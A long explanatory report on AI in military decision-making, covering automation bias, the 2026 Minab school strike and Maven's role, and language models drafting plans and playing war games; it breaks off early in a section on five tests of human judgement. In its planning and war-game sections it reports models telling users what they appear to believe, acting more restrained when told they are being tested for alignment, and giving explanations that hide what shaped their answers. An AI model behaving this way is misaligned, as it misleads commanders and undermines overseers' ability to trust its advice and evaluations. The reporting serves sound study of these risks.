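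Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, apply this worry to commanders. They start from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. They argue that this ability develops through practice and erodes when commanders defer to software. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and nobody is left to notice what those models can't recognise. Their argument is theoretical, and a decline in command intuition would be hard to measure.

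CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) describes an August 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by Probasco, whose research made the 20-person result widely known. The essay examines how growing use of AI could affect human judgement in the US military as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. The concern is therefore not limited to people who doubt that the software works.

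The best military evidence is older and comes from Patriot crews, who by 2003 had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. Training priorities caused much of that loss, so the case doesn't prove that automation alone erodes skill. But it shows that a force can lose a skill during years when it seems unnecessary and discover the loss only in combat.

The skills most worth keeping are those that staff need when the software fails, including knowing how it tends to fail. Losing others, such as copying coordinates between terminals, matters little to most headquarters. Frequent changes of model make it harder to learn how the software fails, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this leaves too little time to map a model's weaknesses, and that operators will bypass a system they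 have learned not to trust. If the experienced analysts have left by then, the remaining staff will have to do the work by hand with little practice.

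## How did a school in Minab come to be struck?

US cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them pupils. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The US military's target database still listed the school building as part of that base, about ten years after a fence had gone up between them.

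The Pentagon has investigated the strike but does not appear to have published its findings. Satellite images, video and missile fragments show what the site was and whose missiles hit it. Accounts of what happened inside the US military are less certain, because almost all of them come from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. The officials agree that the database was out of date, but disagree about how much commanders and Maven Smart System contributed to the strike.

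### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink.

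Whoever first entered the building in the database may well have been right at the time. The base next door was still a lawful target in 2026, which made the mistake harder to notice than if the whole site had changed. A planner who only asked whether the IRGC navy still used the site would have found that it did.

Comparing a recent image with an old file on the base would have shown that the file needed updating. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) examined an image from 1 December 2025, less than three months before the war. It shows people in front of the walled-off school, and new gates and two probable new guard positions at the base.

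### A note in the wrong system

At least one analyst noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst flagged it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs MIDB, is supposed to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. So even after someone noticed an error, somebody still had to enter the correction in the right place.

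Staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school, but nobody updated the entry. The New York Times reported that the imagery they used was seven years old. If so, the age of the imagery can't fully explain the mistake, because the fence and the play area had been there for at least two years by 2019. Reviewers either missed these signs or saw them and didn't change the entry. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a former US intelligence officer who writes as dolos thinks it more likely that they missed them. Dolos suggests that an analyst who has looked at hundreds of targets finds it easier to keep an existing assessment than to argue for a new one. Dolos admits this is speculation, but it fits the experiments on anchoring.

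Too few people were doing this work. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer, reports that the DIA had also concentrated more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy. Updating the file on a small naval base in Minab was probably a low priority until the war made Iran's navy a main target.

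### Warnings before the war

In July, CNN reported that commanders knew they were working with old intelligence. According to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), three sources said senior officials had received messages that the information behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway, for reasons of "expediency", two of the sources said. Another CNN report, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, which the sources said contributed directly to the strike on the school.

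If these sources are right, the warnings were the best chance to prevent the strike, because they were recent and reached people who could have held targets back. The faulty entry was years old, and perhaps no one still working on Iran knew about it. It isn't publicly known whether a warning was attached to the Minab entry or covered Iranian targets in general. Staff would have known exactly what to check if the entry had been flagged. A general warning about a list of more than a thousand targets would have been easier to set aside, since acting on it could have meant delaying much of the attack.

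According to The New Arab's summary of CNN's report, analysts could not update every target file before the strikes began. But commanders could have started with the targets whose files were up to date and postponed the others. They had been planning for months, and for some targets years, so they were partly responsible for the shortage of time in the last days.

Normal procedure should have led someone to recheck the target. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with newer imagery or data from the NGA. US doctrine also provides for target vetting, a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence, but makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included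 vetting. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who started from the DIA's label would not have found the error.

### The specialists who did not assess the site

Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled it back dramatically before the war, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the Minab site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

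The loss of these specialists mattered because they look for who else is at a site, while targeting analysts look for whether the IRGC navy uses it. A civilian-harm specialist would probably have found the mistake quickly, since the school had been online for years and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Still, nobody has said how many of the first day's targets a full team would have had time to examine, so we can't be sure that it would have checked the Minab site.

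### How the site got onto the list

In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official described the usual process. Specialists designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with several layers of oversight. After that, it may go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. Planners then use Maven to generate target lists from the database, sometimes with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model. They can reorder the lists by measures such as distance or the probability of destroying the target.

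Bloomberg reported in September, according to EconoTimes, that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

The official's description makes it more likely that Maven "recommended" the school by putting an entry that people had already labelled as military on that day's list than by examining the building and concluding that it was military. Neither of the two measures the official named would have ranked the school lower for having an old record, and a fixed building with known coordinates is fairly easy to destroy, whatever is inside it.

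Even so, the software may have made the error more convincing. Just Security suggests that a tool like Maven may have "laundered" the old label by giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence". That is more likely if users could not see how old the record was. Nobody outside the military knows whether Maven displayed the record's date.

### The attack

The missiles hit between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were in the school, according to Just Security. They were Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Just Security counts three hits, while the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counts two missiles. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents. The second missile hit that room. It isn't known whether anyone in the US military checked the result of the first hit before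 the next missile arrived, or could still have stopped that missile.

The death counts vary, partly because some date from the first days. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on lists of the dead with names and ages on body bags and caskets, but did not produce its own total. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article hostile to the US administration, gives the Minab prosecutor's final count. That count includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child.

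| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, final count | 156 | 120 pupils | Crust News |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | 157 | 123 | EconoTimes |
| Information received by the UN, July | At least 168 | Not given | EconoTimes |
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | Not given | Human Rights Watch |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |

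The prosecutor and the UN mission had months to check names, so their figures are probably the most reliable. But they may have used some of the same Iranian records, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation. The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, and confusing the two could explain some of the higher counts. Many reports call the school a girls' school, although the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

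### Were humans or AI to blame?

The first detailed explanations pointed to human error rather than software. In March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the analysts who had compiled and reviewed the target lists. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in more information than the existing system of human review. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause and called the strike "human error in wartime".

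CNN's July report then shifted attention to the commanders who bypassed the warnings, and Bloomberg's September report shifted it to Maven and the staff who trusted the system. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon's unpublished findings cite flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI.

These accounts mostly fit together. The March account explains why the label was wrong, CNN's explains why doubts about the data didn't delay the attack, and Bloomberg's explains how the site came to be on the list that day. The main conflict is over whether AI contributed at all, and on that question the later reporting deserves more weight. The March sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike, before investigators submitted their first findings in April, while Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the internal review. But Bloomberg's sources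 may have had their own reasons to blame a computer system rather than fellow officers, and outsiders can't check their account against the records.

A single error, even a disastrous one, is also weak evidence of "overreliance". CNN's report makes the charge more convincing, because staff who had been told that the underlying files were years old had good reason to trust a list built from those files less, however well the software had worked before. But it is not clear that the people using Maven were the ones who received the warnings.

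### Would the strike have happened without Maven?

Stopping the strike would have required something different at each of the six steps below. The entries about warnings, civilian-harm staff and Maven rely on unnamed sources.

| Step | What made the difference | What could have stopped the strike |
|---|---|---|
| The label stayed military after 2016 | Data, and too few people to maintain it | One corrected entry in MIDB |
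| The 2019 note went unseen | Software, because two systems had no link | Automatic transfer of the note |
| Targets stayed on the list despite warnings | Command choice | Holding back targets with old files |
| No specialist assessed civilian harm | Staffing, after cuts ordered from above | An internet search for the site |
| Maven put the site on the first-day list | Software working from bad data | A rule that pushed old records down the list |
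| Commanders approved the attack | Command choice, perhaps with too much trust in Maven | A current satellite image |

The targeting error could easily have happened without Maven. Planners would have drawn their list from the same database with the same wrong label, only more slowly. The closest precedent is from the Kosovo war in 1999, when the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. China had told the State Department a year earlier that its embassy had moved, but nobody entered this in the military database. Several agencies reviewed the target, but they were repeating the CIA's original mistake, so their agreement was no evidence that the target was correct. Staff were under pressure to find targets then too, because the NATO commander, General Wesley Clark, wanted 2,000.

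But speed may have mattered more to the deaths in Minab than to the targeting error. Without Maven, Central Command would probably have attacked fewer places on the first day. The base might still have been among them, since Iran's navy was a priority. If Central Command had struck it later, the school might well have been empty, because parents were already being called to fetch their children as the attack began. This is a guess, but it shows how a tool can affect who dies even if it only speeds up work on a target list.

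Software might have prevented the strike if it had compared the database with recent images or a public map and flagged the building for a person to check. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that militaries use decision support systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A system set up to add targets would not necessarily search for evidence that one should be removed. O'Connor also reports the view of former officials that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while people may have been unable to keep up.

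If CNN's sources are right, the decision to go ahead despite the warnings mattered more than the software, on the available evidence. If the Pentagon's report showed that the warnings never covered Minab, the unlinked databases and the missing civilian-harm review would become more important.

### The UN findings and the official position

On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. EconoTimes describes the crime as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, reports that the mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the US had intentionally targeted the building.

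That conclusion about aim agrees with the American accounts, since officers had created coordinates for the building, but it doesn't by itself show that they knew the building was a school. According to Crust News, the mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Just Security's earlier analysis, written before CNN reported the warnings, argued that a mistake based on old data would not be a war crime if nobody involved knew what the building was. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

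The US government has never formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks, and by June was saying "Mistakes are made." In July, he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake might be the cause, but doubted that a conclusive report was possible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

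Yet the military had strong evidence early on. After an important strike, analysts normally carry out a three-stage battle damage assessment. Cohen reports that they finished the first two stages within a week and that these indicated US responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the DIA usually studies all the relevant intelligence. Sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage. The official added that the failures went back years and needed more examination.

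Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (*Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The elections have passed, and the report still seems to be unpublished. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews with those involved, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran.

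### Changes to Maven and to target review

Before any findings came out, Central Command worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's September reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information in the process and has tightened the rules for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

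These changes address several of the failures at Minab. An automatic comparison with public sources might have found the school, and a compulsory refresh would have required someone to look at a newer image. But if CNN's account is right, commanders already had warnings in February and went ahead, so a new flag in Maven would have helped only if they had treated it differently from those warnings.

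Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the official intelligence databases. If it flags a building as a probable school and an analyst agrees, someone has to change the record in MIDB. Otherwise the old label remains for the next planner, much as it did after the analyst's note in 2019.

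## What changes when language models propose the plan?

At Minab, planners most likely worked from an entry that people had typed into a database years earlier. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead write a new summary of the situation, propose several ways to attack and draft a briefing that recommends one of them. This work is harder to check than a yellow box because there is no single image to compare it with, and its worst mistake may be something it leaves out.

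### From an order to a briefing

Military staffs start planning with mission analysis, in which they read the order from higher headquarters, the intelligence reports and the commander's guidance. They list the tasks, limits, assumptions and risks, and restate the mission in one sentence. Then they develop several courses of action, compare them and brief the commander, who picks one. Finally, they turn the choice into a written order.

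Nearly all of this is text, so a language model can take part at every step. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which a model extracts tasks and objectives from a written order and a simulation later compares the candidate plans numerically. COA-GPT, an experimental program summarised in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), takes mission information as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds. Plan generators can also work from tables and formulas. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for the Swedish defence research agency that generates thousands of alternatives for a battalion and scores them with figures from field manuals, which an officer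 can look up.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three US Army captains describe how their brigade, part of the 101st Airborne Division, used language models at a training centre in Louisiana. One tool pulled the tasks, limits and deadlines out of the division's order, and within an hour the brigade had sent its battalions a first warning of what was coming. Later, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for 20 minutes while colleagues added details. Half an hour later, software had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. The brigade produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours.

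The officers developed courses of action by hand at the map instead of asking the software for them, which the captains call the most important finding of the exercise. But the work they did give the software also shapes the plan. If the software misses a restriction during mission analysis, the officers' plan can violate that restriction even if they design it entirely by hand.

### Models in Maven and other tools

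The public evidence on Maven Smart System is stronger for language models helping to produce lists and reports than for them proposing whole plans. After Minab, a former defence official said that planners had sometimes used Anthropic's Claude to help generate target lists. In June 2026 the Marine Corps added an AI tool for operational reports (Terrill, 2026, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*). Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, the Pentagon's AI chief said in Defense One. That saves work, but it may leave staff with fewer independent sources to check a summary against. Palantir's MetaConstellation has a similar text interface, and Wood and colleagues report that users can ask it in plain English to clarify its recommendations.

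Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is designed for military planning. It has run at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* cites results from the project and promises to cut planning time by 36 percent. This figure is weak evidence because it comes from the seller, and it doesn't measure the quality of the plans.

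The three captains write that Russia and China have both prioritized AI for command and control for several years. Some research prototypes also use Chinese models. MilChat, built on Alibaba's open Qwen model, works offline and answers questions about enemy equipment, so it is closer to a reference book than to a planner.

### Software against staff officers

In 2025, the US Air Force compared planning software with military staff in a series of experiments called DASH. The teams had to work out, for example, how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available.

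| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, output | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3, time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| DASH-3, plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Major General Robert Claude said that some of the software's plans in DASH-2 would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. The Department of War, however, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true if the human staff also produced plans that would have failed, as they often did in DASH-3.

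The DASH-3 result is impressive, but the conditions favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports several caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People forgot parts of the briefing package, which was about 20 pages long, while the company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet in it so that its software could read them. The comparison is also between the best of several tools, at 97 percent, and the human participants in general, at 48 percent.

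Neither that article nor Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, identifies who judged the plans or which tools used language models. Neither gives a score for officers working with the software, which is how the Air Force intends to use it. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

A later test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), used messier documents. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and partly contradictory. Twenty current models wrote mission analyses of up to 3,000 words, and a separate model graded them against 1,257 requirements that the experts had set, such as naming a particular limit on the operation.

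The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Briefs from the main group of 16 models included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49 percent of those that had to be pieced together from several facts, and 33 percent of those that required a planning judgement. The models did worst on what the commander would need to find out next, at 31 percent.

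These scores can't be compared with a human staff's performance because no planning team wrote briefs for the same test. Each brief would have taken a team a week or more. The four planners who checked a sample of the grades also agreed with one another only moderately, and the word limit forced models to leave things out. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software, though a test on which every model misses so much is unlikely to help sell it.

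The gap between 97 and 62 percent probably exists because the tasks differed. The DASH tools matched known aircraft to known targets using clean data, while the models in *MA-Bench* had to work out what the problem was.

### Options, prose and reasons

Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the options for a single problem. A person or software has to cut the 300 to a handful before the commander chooses. If software does this, its ranking may matter more than its ability to generate plans. Human staff also discard options before a briefing, but a commander can ask them what they rejected and why.

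Omissions have a similar effect in written analysis. About 60 percent of the missed requirements in *MA-Bench* were points the brief never mentioned. In a scenario about protecting civilians in Cuba, a table named seven partner governments. The brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but called the governments only "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate and reads well, but staff planning from it wouldn't know whose airfields they could ask to use. The brief also listed the regime's weaknesses without explaining how protecting civilians would exploit them.

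Apart from any contract limits on military use, a developer's settings can remove whole plans. A content filter cut off all of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs on one crisis and four out of five on another. The briefs stopped mid-sentence with no explanation, so this kind of gap is easy to see.

Fluent prose makes other errors harder to see. The three captains call polished but wrong text "hidden confidence." Their tools got unit names wrong, invented plausible names for control measures that weren't in the original order, and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. In combat, any of these errors could lead one unit to fire on another. The captains credit their section chiefs with catching the errors, which is encouraging, but they could count only the errors that somebody caught. A model's draft can be equally smooth throughout, whereas a tired officer's draft often has gaps and crossings-out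 where the officer was unsure, so the next reader knows where to look.

An officer can ask the model to explain its recommendation, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out cues that had affected their answers. An officer can still use the explanation to judge whether, for example, the argument for crossing a river at night is sound. The explanation is much less useful for finding out whether something irrelevant, such as the order of the documents, changed the recommendation.

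Chupilkin also cites evidence that models adjust their answers to what users appear to believe. If a commander's guidance hints at a preference for attacking from the north, and the model then recommends the north with five good reasons, the commander may take this for independent support. Human subordinates flatter commanders too, but a commander who knows the staff can learn whose agreement means little. The same commander may be slower to suspect that a program's recommendation reflects the hint in the guidance.

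### War games with current models

Researchers have mostly studied how language models behave in crises by having them act as national leaders. This exaggerates the models' role, since armed forces use them as aids, but it can reveal tendencies that might also affect the advice they give.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose what to do. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

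Deadlines changed the results sharply. Claude won every game against its rivals without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 percent with one. Each percentage comes from eight games or fewer, but the results suggest that a test without time pressure may poorly predict how a model will behave in a crisis. The models' refusal to withdraw is harder to interpret, because a game with winners and losers may have encouraged it.

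*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on a much larger scale. Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but they chose to threaten or use them in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model.

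When models were asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asks once has no sign that the next answer might be different. Repeating the question would reveal this inconsistency, but consistent answers don't necessarily reflect good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

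Models also chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when they advised the United States (about 10 percent). Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account.

Neither study included human players, so they can't show whether current models are more aggressive than people. An older experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 107 national security experts and language models responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, found that all five models it tested escalated at first. A 2025 follow-up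 with 12 newer models had similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Developers have since replaced the models in all these experiments, so the results are better evidence of what to test for than of how today's models behave.

### The decision to go to war

Toni Erskine and Steven Miller argue that the debate about AI weapons draws attention away from the war room, where a small group of leaders decides whether to use force at all. Senior officers advise them on the enemy's strength, the available options and the likely results. Erskine, Miller and colleagues worry that leaders and their advisers will also develop automation bias, lose skills and be unable to explain how a system reached its conclusions. The last problem is especially serious in a democracy, where leaders have to justify a war to the public.

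Errors are also harder to catch in a language model's plan than in targeting. Analysts review thousands of images and eventually learn that a model performs poorly on snowy ones. A government rarely has to decide whether to go to war, and it never finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Chupilkin tested how 20 language models weigh the decision to start a war. Each model played a leader who was considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The prompt gave forecasts of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, each either high or low. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each of the 32 combinations. Chupilkin then repeated the test with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

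With that sentence, average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for every model. The chance of success was the most influential forecast for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths became the most influential for 12 when it was included. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less, as the weight given to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

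A defence ministry that announces it is testing a model's values may therefore see more restraint in the test than its officers will see when they later use the model. Chupilkin cautions that the scenario was artificial and that low scores don't make a model safe for military use. The experiment also doesn't show how much other changes in wording would matter, such as signs that a president wants a quick victory.

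The influence of the success forecast matters because military staffs supply such forecasts, and a language model may have helped write them. In *MA-Bench*, briefs contained roughly a quarter of the mistakes that graders checked for, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Suppose a report says an enemy's air defences are "moderately likely" to be out of action, and a summary drops the word "moderately". The next planner assumes that aircraft can fly safely and raises the estimated odds of success. A leader who weighs the options carefully can still be misled by that estimate.

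Such assumptions can be hard to see in numbers. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) compares AI planning with the US use of enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated the counts, which in any case couldn't measure the enemy's determination. A later study that Gallitelli cites found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the counts an effective measure. A language model can at least discuss morale or public support, but if a simulation then ranks the plans by casualties and speed, that discussion may not affect the ranking.

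Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader could keep that promise while choosing from options that a model had drafted, and the same is true of Admiral Cooper's assurance about targeting.

### Can a model widen the choice?

The strongest evidence for these tools is that human staffs also overlook things. In 2024 the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University ran a simulated conflict over Taiwan in which a human team and an AI team each acted as the US National Security Council. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the AI team proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human team had considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such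 ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them.

This result comes from one game, and it is easier to agree with a good idea afterwards than to find time for it during a crisis. The human team had concentrated on what it saw as the most pressing issues, which may have been sensible. But the result fits how these models work. A program that can list 20 considerations in seconds will probably include some that a tired team has missed, even if it is bad at judging which matter.

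It is less clear whether a model can also counter groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave some students a language model in four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that students used it most in mission analysis and less later, when the team was choosing between plans. They often turned to each other instead, so the model contributed least to the discussion when the group was settling on an answer.

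Students were also more willing to consult the model outside their own field. An artillery officer was much keener to use it when assigned to plan supplies than when planning artillery. Help is most valuable to officers working outside their field, but they are also least able to notice a mistake there. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, those who consulted the model often found its answers redundant. These findings come from surveys and usage data rather than a controlled comparison, and the students were new to the tool.

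A staff might get more real disagreement by asking several models than by asking one model five times, since much of the variety in one model's answers is chance and not reasoned objection. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences between 27 of the 28 pairs of models on escalation, but between no pairs on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. In *MA-Bench*, however, every model did worst on planning judgements, and omissions made up nearly the same share of each model's failures. A second model's answer may therefore contradict the first one's recommendation and still omit the same consideration.

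The brigade in Louisiana used a model in a way that avoids some of these problems. Its executive officer asked the model for difficult questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting. Wasting a few minutes on a bad question is a much smaller risk than leaving a bad plan unquestioned, which can get people killed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of civilian writing tasks, also supports questioning plans. Prompting people to examine the assumptions behind an AI-written plan reduced over-reliance more than asking them "what if" questions did, without adding to their mental workload. The aids that people found most helpful did not necessarily improve their performance, so a commander's praise for a planning tool is weak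 evidence that it works.

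## Where does aiding end and deciding begin?

A commander can choose freely among three plans drafted by a language model but may have no say over which plans it left out. American officials respond to this concern by pointing out that a person gives final approval, as Admiral Cooper did in March 2026. Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says* reports that Vice President J.D. Vance gave Air Force Academy graduates the same message.

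### The argument from approval

The reasoning behind these assurances has three steps:

1. Whoever has the authority to approve a strike decides it.
2. A human approves every strike.
3. Therefore, humans decide every strike.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to reject one of them.

The second premise is probably true of American strikes on Iran. Even the most critical accounts of Minab describe commanders who approved the attack. But approval can mean very little. The Patriot officer who readied his launchers in 2003 didn't realise that his order would let the system fire. The premise also covers only what reaches an approver. Cooper said that humans also decide "what not to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. But when software leaves out a truck that scored just below the threshold, nobody has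 decided to spare it. That omission rarely harms civilians, but leaving the smaller bomb off a list of weapons might.

The first premise has a deeper problem, because "decide" has two meanings. A university president who signs every degree certificate decides who gets a degree in the narrow sense that no degree is valid without the signature, which the president could in principle refuse. In the fuller sense, the examiners decide, because their judgement settles who passes.

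Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024) as an outside researcher, uses the narrow sense. "Only a human can make a decision," he writes, even if the person just does what the software proposes. By that definition, the official conclusion is always true of a support system, however carelessly people approve its proposals, so it doesn't show whether anyone examined the target.

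In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. He asks whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment". This is a better and more demanding standard than who signed, but applying it requires some way to tell when people have exercised judgment.

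### Five tests

Five tests can help to show whether someone decided a strike in the fuller sense.

*Authority* means that the rules let the person approve or refuse. It is the only test that the official argument applies.

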